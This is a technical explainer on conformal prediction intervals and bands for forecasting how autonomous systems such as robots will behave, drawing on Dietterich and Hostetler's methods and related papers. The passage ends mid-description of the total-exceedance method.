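# Conditional prediction intervals for the future behaviour of autonomous systems

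## What is a prediction interval for an autonomous system's behaviour?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observed value with a stated probability. For an autonomous system, such as a delivery robot or the controller of a heating plant, the value describes how a task will turn out. The interval is conditional when its endpoints depend on the system's situation at the time of the forecast. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) introduces the idea with a personal robot whose owner wants to send it across a campus to fetch breakfast from the cafeteria. Whether the robot returns with the food depends on the weather, the battery charge, the time of day and obstacles on the way. The owner would like to know how the trip may go before starting the robot. Dietterich and Hostetler observe that most research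 on trustworthy AI explains a system's behaviour after the fact, which is too late to help the owner.

### One starting state, many outcomes

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step t the system is in a state s_t, which for the robot would include its position, its battery charge, the weather and the people on the path. The system takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, a number that scores the step, and the environment moves to a new state. The next state and the reward are random, and their probabilities depend on the present state and action but not on anything earlier. This condition is called the Markov property. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, note that most systems of interest either have the property or acquire it once the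 state contains more information. For example, if the probabilities of the robot's next state depend on how fast its battery has been draining, the drain rate can be included in the present state.

A policy, written π, is the fixed rule the system uses to choose its action in each state. The breakfast robot learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, but it no longer learns while it is out on the errand. Following π for H time steps, where H is the horizon, produces a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards from s_0 to s_H. Two runs from the same state will generally produce different trajectories because, for example, a lecture hall may empty onto the path during only one of them. Each starting state therefore has its own probability distribution over trajectories, which is narrow for some states and wide for others.

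The user picks a behaviour summary b, a number computed from the trajectory, because the full trajectory is too much to forecast and more than the owner needs. Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, use the total reward, r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(H−1). b could also be the trip's duration, the energy used or the smallest distance to a pedestrian. Cairoli and colleagues forecast a signed number that measures how far a trajectory satisfies or violates a formal safety rule, and *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) poses the same task for any state of an unknown random process. The choice of b matters because a robot that knocks over a bicycle but still delivers breakfast may finish with a fairly high total reward, and a forecast of that total would not reveal the collision. To address this, Dietterich and Hostetler record one number at every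 time step, so that a large negative value marks trouble when it happens and a value of +1 at the last step marks a delivery.

For a given starting state s, let F(y | s) be the probability that b is at most y. The α-quantile is the smallest y for which F(y | s) reaches α, so at least 5% of runs from s end at or below the 0.05-quantile, and at least 95% end at or below the 0.95-quantile. A prediction interval with miss rate δ, the permitted probability that the interval does not contain the actual value, runs from the δ/2-quantile to the (1 − δ/2)-quantile. At most δ/2 of the probability lies below this range and at most δ/2 above it, so the range contains b with probability at least 1 − δ. A single quantile can also be informative. For example, if the 0.1-quantile of the safety measure is zero, about one run in ten from that state will break the rule.

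All this supposes that somebody knows F. For a real robot nobody does, and the quantiles have to come from recorded runs.

### The outcome and its average

A prediction interval differs from a confidence interval for the expected return (the average total reward from a state), though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that from the owner's door the trip takes 20 minutes in 80% of runs and 45 minutes in the other 20%, when the robot finds a gate shut and has to go round. The average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 45 = 25 minutes, and the standard deviation is 10 minutes.

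An engineer who does not know the average can estimate it from n recorded trips, with a standard error of 10/√n minutes. A hundred trips give a 95% confidence interval of about two minutes either side of the estimate, and ten thousand trips narrow it to about 12 seconds either side. With enough trips, the engineer can estimate the average as precisely as needed.

Yet no trip ever takes 25 minutes. Neither possible duration has a probability of 90%, so a 90% prediction interval for the next trip must stretch from 20 to 45 minutes, and it is just as wide after ten thousand recorded trips as after a million. More data sharpen the engineer's knowledge of the distribution, but the gate will still be shut on one morning in five. (The interval also takes in durations such as 30 minutes that never occur. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive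 inference*, allow a prediction set to consist of several separate pieces, which here would be the two points 20 and 45.)

Much of the earlier theory of reinforcement learning concerned the average. Dietterich and Hostetler cite confidence intervals for the value function, which gives the expected reward from a state onwards, and contrast them with their own intervals for the reward that a run actually collects. The average is useful to someone who will send out a robot a thousand times and cares only about the total, but it is a poor guide for someone who depends on a single run. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, give a more serious example from medicine, where a treatment policy can look beneficial on average while it harms particular groups of patients.

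### Valid and efficient

The coverage of an interval is the probability that it contains the actual value. In an experiment, coverage is the share of test runs in which the interval contained the actual value. An interval is valid if its coverage is at least 1 − δ, and efficient if it is no wider than validity requires.

Neither validity nor narrowness is useful alone. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is valid for every δ but gives the owner no information. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a paper on the theory of prediction, makes the same point about the set of all possible outcomes, which has coverage 1 and the greatest possible length. At the other extreme, the single-point forecast "25 minutes" has zero width and, in the example above, zero coverage, even though it is the best possible estimate of the average.

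The aim is to find the narrowest valid interval, but which one is narrowest depends on which intervals are allowed. If we raise the miss rate in the breakfast example to δ = 0.2, the interval between the 0.1-quantile and the 0.9-quantile still runs from 20 to 45 minutes, and no narrower interval leaves at most 10% of the probability on each side. The single value of 20 minutes is enough if the misses don't have to be balanced between the two sides, since it is right in 80% of cases. *Bayes with No Shame* therefore defines efficiency only relative to a declared class of competing methods.

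A wide interval can be a good one when the outcome is hard to predict. Dietterich and Hostetler forecast the running cost of a policy that removes an invasive plant, tamarisk, from a simulated river network with seven stretches. When five stretches start out invaded and two native, the interval is wide because seeds spread by chance, which makes the cost uncertain. If there were no invasive plants at the start, the interval would be narrow and close to zero. A conservation manager who sees the wide interval might borrow money to treat the river more heavily in the early years, or spend the budget elsewhere.

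Width can also come from a poor model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that when the underlying model fits the data badly, a method that guarantees coverage must produce large prediction sets, in the extreme case infinite ones. The user cannot tell from the width alone whether the world is unpredictable or the model is bad. Cairoli and colleagues separate the two in a simulator. They run 500 trajectories from each test state, measure the range that holds the required share of outcomes, and compare its width with that of their predicted interval. Any excess width comes from the method. This test isn't possible outside a simulator, because nobody can put a robot back in exactly the same state 500 times.

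Efficiency is also the reason for making the interval depend on the situation. Guyer and Dietterich point out that constant-width intervals tend to be wider than necessary when the spread of outcomes varies from case to case, as it usually does in forecasts over time, because uncertainty accumulates with each step. For example, an interval wide enough for a trip through a snowstorm is far wider than needed for a trip on a dry day.

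### What the guarantee averages over

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a model to predict the whole distribution of future reward, which gives quantiles for any state. Dietterich and Hostetler note that these quantiles are approximate and have no finite-sample guarantee. Repeated simulation from the current state can approximate the true distribution as closely as the simulator and the number of runs allow, but Cairoli and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding to use while a system is operating. A trained neural network can instead return an interval within microseconds.

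A finite-sample guarantee holds for the number of runs actually collected, whether 200 or 20,000. An asymptotic guarantee, such as the one Gan and colleagues prove for rewards summed over an unlimited horizon, becomes exact only as the data grow without bound. Conformal prediction sets the size of an interval from the ranked errors of a model on recorded runs. Its guarantee is finite-sample and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model.

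It does need the runs to be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Independent runs whose starting states come from one distribution are exchangeable. Runs picked at random without replacement from one large log are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent. If a robot's battery wears out over the year, its runs are not exchangeable, because December runs will tend to differ from January runs. The successive states within a single run are not exchangeable either. The recorded runs and the new run must be exchangeable together, so the trip the owner is about to start has to be, statistically, one more of the same kind.

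Under that condition the guarantee reads

P( lo(s_0) ≤ b ≤ hi(s_0) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where lo(s_0) and hi(s_0) are the ends of the interval for starting state s_0. Everything turns on what the P ranges over. It covers the chance events during the run, but also the draw of the starting state and the draw of the calibration set, the recorded trajectories that serve only to correct the interval. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. It is a statement about the long-run share of successes over all the situations in which the robot might start, and over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected.

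Take two starting situations. On 80% of mornings the paths are dry and the trip is easy; on 20% they are icy and the trip is hard. Let the intervals contain the actual duration on every dry morning but on only half of the icy ones. The average coverage is

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%,

and the 90% guarantee holds to the letter. An owner who looks out at the ice, reads "90%" on the screen and sends the robot is in fact relying on a coin toss. The dry mornings pay for this in their own way, since intervals that never miss there are probably wider than they need to be.

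More generally, if the hard situation makes up a share p of all starts, its coverage can fall to 1 − δ/p without breaking the guarantee, and to zero once p is no larger than δ. Dietterich and Hostetler describe this worst case as a region of starting states in which the interval always fails. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions may be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. The rarer a situation is, the less a marginal guarantee limits failures in it, and for a robot the rare situations are often the dangerous ones. The average coverage also holds only for a particular mix of mornings. In a January when half the mornings are icy, the same intervals cover only 75% of trips, because the new trips are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones.

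A 90% prediction interval widens on ice and narrows on dry ground, so a user can easily assume that the 90% was worked out for ice specifically. Dietterich and Hostetler call their intervals "semi-conditional" because the interval depends on the situation but its coverage is guaranteed only on average over situations. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* lists this likely misinterpretation among the method's limitations. Specialists can blur the distinction too. Cairoli and colleagues state their monitoring problem as coverage of at least 1 − δ given the current state, but the theorem behind their intervals guarantees that coverage only on average over states. Users want the stronger property, an input-conditional guarantee, but no method can provide it exactly for every possible distribution with intervals of useful width.

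## How can recorded runs yield an interval with a guarantee?

Suppose the owner of the breakfast robot has a log of 299 independent trips, all made under the same conditions, and wants a 90% prediction interval for the duration of the next one. A model trained on all 299 trips can predict that duration, but its errors on those trips are a poor guide to its errors on new ones, because training reduces the errors on the trips it uses. Split conformal prediction instead trains the model on part of the log and measures its errors on the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit the method to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and co-workers.

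### Split conformal prediction

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the log at random into a training set, here 200 trips, and a calibration set of n = 99 trips.
2. Train a model on the 200 trips to predict the duration from the starting state.
3. Give each calibration trip a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the actual value disagrees with the model's prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute error in minutes.
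4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one with rank k = ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With δ = 0.1 and n = 99, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90.

If the 90th smallest score is 6 minutes and the model predicts 24 minutes for this morning's trip, the interval runs from 18 to 30 minutes.

The proof ranks the new trip's unknown score together with the 99 calibration scores. None of these 100 trips was used in training, so their scores are exchangeable, just as the trips are. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. The 90th smallest calibration score is 6 minutes, and a new score of at most 6 minutes means that the trip's duration falls inside the interval.

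For other values of n and δ, the same counting argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up, this coverage is at least 1 − δ and less than 1 − δ + 1/(n + 1). The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives both bounds.

The "+ 1" accounts for the new trip, and it matters when data are scarce. With ten calibration trips and a 90% target, the formula gives rank ⌈9.9⌉ = 10 and a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Without the "+ 1", an engineer would take the ninth smallest score, and the coverage would be only 9/11, or 82%.

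The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the distribution, but it does require the engineer to fix the scoring rule without looking at the calibration trips. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds if someone builds two models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. This selection favours a model that happened to do well on those trips.

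Splitting the log leaves fewer trips for training the model. An older variant, full conformal prediction, uses every trip for both training and calibration, but it requires retraining the model for each candidate value of the new trip's duration. Lindemann and colleagues use only the split version to avoid this retraining.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The rank k can't exceed n, because there are only n scores to choose from. This requires (1 − δ)(n + 1) ≤ n. Multiplying out gives δ(n + 1) ≥ 1, or

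n ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

A miss rate of 0.1 therefore needs at least 9 calibration runs, 0.05 needs 19, 0.01 needs 99 and 0.001 needs 999. With fewer runs, the method can only return an infinite interval. At 25 minutes a trip, the breakfast robot would need more than 400 hours for the 999 calibration trips alone.

With the minimum of (1 − δ)/δ runs, k equals n, so the largest score sets the interval's width. A single calibration trip on which the robot got stuck in a doorway for an hour would then widen every later interval.

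### Quantile regression

The intervals so far extend 6 minutes either side of the prediction every morning, whatever the weather. One way to vary the width is to divide each error by a prediction of the typical error size in that situation. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) identifies a weakness in this approach. The model of error size is fitted to errors on the training set, which are smaller than errors on new data and are close to zero for a neural network that fits its training data almost perfectly.

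Their alternative starts from quantile regression, which trains a model to predict a chosen quantile of the outcome instead of its average. The training minimises the pinball loss. For an α-quantile, an actual value y and a prediction ŷ, the loss is

α(y − ŷ) if y > ŷ, and (1 − α)(ŷ − y) otherwise.

With α = 0.95, a trip that takes 10 minutes longer than predicted adds 9.5 to the loss, while a trip that takes 10 minutes less adds only 0.5. Raising the prediction ŷ slightly reduces the loss by α times the increase for every trip longer than ŷ, and adds 1 − α times the increase for every shorter trip. The two effects cancel when a share α of the trips is shorter than ŷ, so the α-quantile of the trip times minimises the loss.

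An engineer can train a model to predict the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles and use them as the ends of a 90% interval. This interval automatically widens on difficult mornings. However, the predicted quantiles are only estimates. For certain models and under certain conditions, they approach the true quantiles as data accumulate, but 90% coverage isn't guaranteed with a finite log. A flexible model can fit its training trips so closely that new trips fall outside the interval too often.

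Romano and colleagues measured this problem on eleven standard datasets, on subjects such as medical spending and bicycle rental. With a target of 90%, the raw intervals from neural networks covered 88.5% of test cases on average, and those from random forests (averages over many decision trees) covered 92.6%. Individual results can be much further from the target than these averages. In earlier work that they cite, the coverage of quantile networks with a 95% target ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

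### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) corrects the raw interval with a calibration set. Let lo and hi be the predicted lower and upper quantiles for a calibration trip, and y its actual duration. The score is

E = max(lo − y, y − hi).

It is positive if the trip fell outside the interval, and then equals the distance to the nearer end. It is negative if the trip fell inside with room to spare. Three invented calibration trips show both cases:

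| Morning | Predicted interval (min) | Actual duration (min) | lo − y | y − hi | Score E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 18 to 24 | 21 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Rain | 20 to 32 | 30 | −10 | −2 | −2 |
| Ice | 25 to 45 | 49 | −24 | +4 | +4 |

The engineer again sorts the scores and takes the one with rank ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉, called Q. The corrected interval for a new trip runs from lo − Q to hi + Q. For example, if Q is the 90th smallest of 99 scores and equals +2 minutes, a dry-morning forecast of 18 to 24 minutes becomes 16 to 26, and an icy-morning forecast of 25 to 45 becomes 23 to 47. The new duration lies in the corrected interval exactly when its score is at most Q, so the same rank argument applies.

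Q can also be negative, which happens when the model is too cautious. If at least 90 of the 99 trip times fell 1.5 minutes or more inside both ends of their predicted intervals, Q is −1.5 or lower. With Q = −1.5, the dry forecast shrinks to 19.5–22.5 minutes and the icy one to 26.5–43.5 minutes, with the same guarantee as before.

Romano and colleagues saw both effects in their experiments. On simulated data whose spread varied strongly from case to case, the constant-width intervals were 2.91 units wide. Scaling by predicted error size reduced the average only to 2.86, while CQR reduced it to 1.99. All three methods covered about 91% of test cases. Across the eleven real datasets, with neural networks as the underlying model, the average width was 2.16 for the constant-width method, 1.81 for the scaled one and 1.40 for CQR, each with coverage close to 90%. CQR had the narrowest intervals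 on ten of the eleven. Its intervals were also narrower on average than those of the raw quantile networks, which averaged 1.49 even though they were trained on the whole training set. Some of that advantage comes from tuning, since Romano and colleagues tuned which quantiles CQR predicted before the correction.

In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) compared CQR with another method that combines conformal prediction with quantile regression, and found that CQR typically gave tighter intervals. They also studied how to divide the data between training and calibration, which Romano and colleagues had split in half. None of these datasets records the runs of an autonomous system, so the comparison of widths may turn out differently for robots, but the coverage guarantee holds for any exchangeable runs.

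The correction Q is the same number in every situation, so only the trained quantiles adapt the interval to ice or rain. If the model underestimates the effect of ice, a Q calculated mostly from runs on dry mornings will not correct the error.

The other is that the misses can all fall on one side. An owner with a lecture at nine cares about trips that take too long and hardly at all about early returns. Romano and colleagues therefore give a version that corrects the two ends separately, each with its own permitted miss rate. A 90% interval can then guarantee that at most 5% of trips take longer than its upper end. Correcting the ends separately increased the average width from 1.40 to 1.58 for the neural networks.

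### Tied scores

The rank argument relied on no two scores being equal. If some are equal, the coverage is still at least 1 − δ, but it can be much higher, and the intervals are then wider than they need to be. Suppose a forecast of the number of deliveries a robot completes in a morning was exactly right in 60 calibration runs and off by one in the other 39. The scores are 60 zeros and 39 ones, so the 61st to 99th smallest are all 1. An engineer who asks for 70% coverage therefore gets the same interval as one who asks for 90%, and an interval of that width would have contained the actual value in every calibration run.

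Dietterich and Hostetler had this problem with ties in simulated battles in the video game StarCraft 2, where the reward counts units destroyed and lost and so takes only whole-number values. Their intervals were surprisingly wide, with coverage as high as 0.98, and several different miss rates produced the same correction. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the rewards, which made ties very rare and the intervals tight except with the smallest calibration set. The guarantee strictly applies to the noisy reward, but this makes little difference as long as the noise is small compared with the differences the user cares about. Romano and colleagues saw the same excess coverage on two datasets of Facebook comment counts.

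### Unlucky calibration sets

An engineer usually calibrates once and then uses the same Q for months, but the marginal guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as mornings. If the 99 calibration trips went unusually smoothly, the scores are too small, so every later interval is too narrow.

When runs are independent and scores are continuous (with no ties), we can calculate exactly how much the coverage varies. For each calibration score, we take the share of all possible trips that would score no higher. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The interval's true coverage is the share for the k-th smallest score. This is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

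For n = 99 and δ = 0.1, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.9, as the marginal guarantee requires, and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 90%, and about 6% give one below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often an engineer draws a calibration set with low coverage.

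Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many runs, though with a simulator that may not matter. Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*, calibrated on 50,000 to 200,000 simulated points and calculated that with 50,000 the coverage would lie between 0.896 and 0.903 with 99% confidence. The calculation treats the points as independent, but their procedure simulates several trajectories from each sampled state. Such trajectories carry less information than the same number from fresh states, so the real variation is probably somewhat larger.

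Measuring coverage on test runs adds noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of the measured coverage, which is wider than the Beta distribution of the true coverage. With 99 calibration runs and 100 test runs, its standard deviation is about 0.042. A measured coverage of 86% therefore does not indicate a fault in the method, although the true coverage may well be below 90%.

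### Guaranteeing the coverage of one calibration set

Some users need more than good coverage on average over calibration sets. Under a calibration-conditional guarantee, the interval built from a calibration set has coverage of at least 1 − δ, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of that set. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) showed that split conformal prediction can meet this requirement with only a change in the rank, provided the runs are independent and not just exchangeable.

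The simplest remedy is to calculate the required rank from the Beta distribution. For n = 99, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the engineer takes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. This score is an upper confidence bound on the quantile that the 90th smallest score only estimates. Dietterich and Hostetler use such a bound. When they repeated a simulated calibration 100 times, their uncorrected method had almost exactly the right coverage on average but fell short in too many repetitions. The corrected method met its target in every setting. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) instead fixes the confidence and computes how many runs are needed to predict which states a system can reach.

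A simpler formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed share can stray from the true probability. In place of 1 − δ, the engineer uses the level

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) applies this correction because its controller keeps a single calibration set for as long as it operates. Vovk calls the inequality simple but somewhat crude. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, for example, the Hoeffding formula requires the 940th smallest score, while the Beta distribution requires only the 916th. With n = 99, the added term is 0.123, which pushes the level above 1, so the formula gives no finite interval. Lee and colleagues therefore require the added term to be smaller than δ.

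The choice of guarantee and formula changes the smallest calibration set that gives a finite interval:

| Miss rate δ | Marginal guarantee | Calibration-conditional, 95% confidence, from the Beta distribution | Calibration-conditional, 95% confidence, from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 29 | 170 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 | 639 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 | about 15,200 |

Lindemann and colleagues list another of Vovk's formulas for small miss rates, which would reduce the last figure to about 1,700. A computer can do the Beta calculation almost instantly, so there is little reason to accept the larger numbers when runs take a lot of time or money.

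"Conditional" has two meanings in this literature. In the first, the guarantee is conditional on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues use this sense when they call their result "Conditional CP", short for conformal prediction. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) also uses it, stating the Beta distribution under the heading "Conditional Coverage of CP". Cairoli and colleagues use "conditional validity" in the second sense, to mean coverage for particular states of the system or particular outcomes, which requires different methods. An engineer who reports "conditional coverage of 90% with 95% confidence" in the first sense has limited the risk of an unlucky calibration set to 5%, but the 90% is still an average across states and outcomes.

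## How can one forecast cover a whole run?

A single interval for the trip's duration does not tell the owner when trouble may come. For that, the owner needs a forecast at every time step, such as a range for the robot's battery charge after each minute. The result is a band with a lower end lo_t and an upper end hi_t at each step t. If b_t is the behaviour summary at step t, the guarantee the owner wants is

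P( lo_t ≤ b_t ≤ hi_t for every t from 1 to H ) ≥ 1 − δ.

### Misses accumulate over the steps

If an engineer calibrates each step separately, so that each interval contains its value in 90% of runs, the share of runs that stay inside all the intervals can be far lower. If misses at different steps were independent, a run of 25 steps would stay inside with probability 0.9^25, or about 7%, and a run of 50 steps with probability about 0.5%. The share could even be zero. With ten steps, every run could miss exactly once, with a different tenth of the runs missing at each step. The share could be as high as 90% if the same 10% of runs missed at every step.

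The Bonferroni correction, which many robotics papers call the union bound, gives each of the H steps in a run a miss rate of δ/H. The probability of at least one miss is then at most δ, the sum of the H separate probabilities, however the misses are related. For H = 50 and δ = 0.1, each interval must have a miss rate of 0.002, or 99.8% coverage.

Such strict intervals need a lot of data. The smallest usable calibration set grows from (1 − δ)/δ runs to H/δ − 1, which is 499 runs in this example and 4,999 for δ = 0.01. In *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, Pang and Margellos (2025) forecast daily Covid-19 cases in UK regions 50 days ahead with 160 calibration series, while the correction needs 333 for a target of 85% and 999 for 95%. The correction produced the same band for targets of 85%, 90% and 95%, presumably because the software used the largest recorded error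 each time. That band contained 92.8% of the test series, which is too few for the 95% target.

The Bonferroni correction also makes the band wider than necessary when errors at different steps are correlated. If misses are independent, the excess is small, because 50 steps with 99.8% coverage each have a joint coverage of 0.998^50, or 90.5%. But a robot that is two minutes late after ten minutes is usually still late after eleven. In the extreme case, a run's error, measured in standard deviations, is the same at every step. If the errors are also normally distributed, a band of 1.64 standard deviations either side is enough for 90% joint coverage. The Bonferroni band extends 3.09 standard deviations either side, so it is 88% wider than necessary.

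### SBox: calibrating the largest deviation

Split conformal prediction calibrates one number per run, so a band for the whole run requires a score that sums up all its steps. Dietterich and Hostetler use the run's largest deviation. Their simplest method, SBox (short for "scaled box"), works as follows:

1. Use the first m of n recorded runs to estimate the mean μ̂_t and standard deviation σ̂_t of b_t at each step.
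2. Give each remaining run i the score c_i = max over t of |b_(i,t) − μ̂_t| / σ̂_t.
3. Sort these n − m scores and let β be the one with rank ⌈(1 − δ)(n − m + 1)⌉.
4. At each step, let the band run from μ̂_t − βσ̂_t to μ̂_t + βσ̂_t.

For example, suppose the battery charge used so far has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point at minute 5, 2 points at minute 15 and 4 points at minute 25. A trip that differs from the average by 1.5, 2 and 4 points at these times has standardised deviations of 1.5, 1 and 1, so its score is 1.5. If β is 2.5, the band extends 2.5, 5 and 10 points either side of the average. Without the division by σ̂_t, the large errors late in the trip would also set the width for the early minutes.

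A new run stays inside the band at every step exactly when its score is at most β, so the rank argument for a single interval still applies. Only whole runs have to be exchangeable, and the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. β automatically reflects this dependence. With 50 normally distributed steps and a 90% target, β is about 1.64 if all the steps move together and about 3.07 if they are independent.

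Dietterich and Hostetler compared SBox with the Bonferroni correction on simulated vectors of ten normally distributed numbers. In each of 100 repetitions, they built the bands from 2,000 vectors, using 50 of those to estimate the means and standard deviations, and tested them on another 5,000. With uncorrelated numbers and an 80% target, the Bonferroni band covered at least 80.8% of the test vectors in four repetitions out of five. When every pair of numbers had a correlation of 0.9, that figure rose to 93.7%, and the band was 33% wider than SBox's. At the strictest miss rate, 0.01, it was 16% wider. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence, although Dietterich and Hostetler describe it as assuming independent misses. It wastes less width when the misses overlap less.

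### SQBox: a band that depends on the starting state

SBox gives the same band for every starting state. SQBox ("scaled quantile box") combines the largest-deviation score with quantile regression, so its band can be wider on an icy morning than on a dry one. SQBox divides the recorded runs into three groups.

The first l runs train two quantile models for each step. From the starting state s_0, they predict the δ′/2-quantile qlo_t(s_0) and the (1 − δ′/2)-quantile qhi_t(s_0) of b_t. Together these predictions form an inner band. For every other run, the exceedance at step t is the distance by which the run lies outside the inner band:

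x_(i,t) = max{ 0, qlo_t(s_0) − b_(i,t), b_(i,t) − qhi_t(s_0) }.

The next m runs give the typical size of the exceedance at each step, σ̂_t = √( (1/m) Σ x_(i,t)² ). The remaining n − l − m runs receive the score c_i = max over t of x_(i,t)/σ̂_t, and β is the score with rank ⌈(1 − δ)(n − l − m + 1)⌉. The final band is

lo_t = qlo_t(s_0) − βσ̂_t and hi_t = qhi_t(s_0) + βσ̂_t.

Unlike the score in conformalized quantile regression, the exceedance cannot be negative. It is zero for any run that stays inside the inner band, however narrowly, so β is never negative and SQBox can widen the inner band but never shrink it. Dietterich and Hostetler therefore recommend an inner miss rate δ′ larger than δ. They found that with δ′ = δ the inner band could be so wide that many exceedances were zero, which left too little information to estimate σ̂_t. They used δ′ = 0.2 in their experiments.

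The correction βσ̂_t changes from step to step but, as in conformalized quantile regression, is the same for every starting state.

SBox and SQBox each have a variant, SBoxCI and SQBoxCI, which replaces β with an upper confidence bound on the same quantile in case the calibration set happens to make β too small. The confidence level is 1 − δ, the same as the target coverage, so a user who asks for 80% coverage gets it with 80% confidence.

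The same idea extends to several behaviour summaries at once. An owner who wants a joint guarantee for battery charge and distance to pedestrians can compute the exceedances for both at every step and take the single largest.

### Tamarisk and StarCraft

Dietterich and Hostetler tested the methods on two simulated tasks. In the tamarisk task, each of the seven stretches of river starts empty, invaded by tamarisk or occupied by a native tree, with equal probability. At every step, a fixed policy determines where to remove tamarisk and where to plant natives, within a budget. The behaviour summary is the total reward so far, which is always negative because it counts the costs of treatment and invasion. The horizon is 50 steps.

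The other task is a battle in StarCraft 2 with a horizon of 57 steps. A Blue team of 5 to 20 units advances on a Red team of 5 to 10 units, and at step 14 Red receives 0 to 15 more units. Blue gains a point for each Red unit destroyed and loses one for each Blue unit destroyed, and the summary is again the running total. When Blue started with 6 units against 5, the 90% band for the final total ran from −6 to +12. With 18 units against 6, it ran from −6 to +14.

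For running totals, the Bonferroni correction would make the intervals much wider than necessary, because an early setback remains in the total at every later step. In one tamarisk run that started with six invaded stretches, six native trees died and were replaced by tamarisk, and one stretch needed treatment four times. The run left its band at step 6. The policy had removed the last tamarisk by step 12, but the money already spent remained in the total.

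For each task, the experiment combined four miss rates (0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01) with four data sizes, from 250 to 2,000 runs each for training and calibration. Each of the 16 configurations had 5,000 test runs. The table also includes CTE and CTECI, two methods that bound a run's total exceedance.

| Method | Tamarisk: targets met | StarCraft: targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression without correction | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
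| SQBox | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| SQBoxCI | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| CTE | 16 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| CTECI | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Dietterich and Hostetler counted a coverage target as met if the upper 99% confidence bound on the measured coverage exceeded the target. This criterion was lenient, since with 5,000 test runs and a 90% target, a measured coverage of about 89% passes.

SQBox's ten failures in StarCraft are consistent with its theorem, which guarantees the right coverage only on average over calibration sets. SQBoxCI's extra protection makes its intervals wider, so Dietterich and Hostetler prefer plain SQBox for tamarisk, where it was sufficient. SQBoxCI succeeded only on average over starting states, and in StarCraft its misses were concentrated in certain kinds of battle.

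The zeros for quantile regression are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Its bands had a miss rate of δ at each separate step, so even perfect quantile models would have missed the joint target unless the misses at different steps coincided. A Bonferroni band built from the same quantile models would have been a harder test, but Dietterich and Hostetler did not try one on these tasks. The 2,000 calibration runs would have been enough to build one over 50 steps for every miss rate tested except 0.01.

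They advise using at least 500 trajectories, because calibration has to estimate extreme quantiles. The strictest setting, 99% confidence in 99% coverage, requires at least 459 calibration scores, since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. In the smallest configuration, only 150 scores were left after estimating σ̂_t. The largest of 150 scores gives 99% coverage with only 78% confidence, so SQBoxCI's success there was likely but not assured.

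The bands also had a cosmetic flaw, because using a separate model for each step can make their outline ragged, even for a running cost that can only grow. Dietterich and Hostetler suggest predicting the quantiles for the whole run together to make the outline smoother.

### Bounding the total exceedance

A band that must contain the entire run counts a brief, tiny excursion as a miss. Some users may prefer a narrower band together with a limit on how far the run will stray from it in total. The CTE method ("conformal total exceedance") shows the user the uncorrected quantile band and a number ĉ. Each calibration run gets the score

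c_i = x_(i,1) + x_(i,2) + … + x_(i,H),

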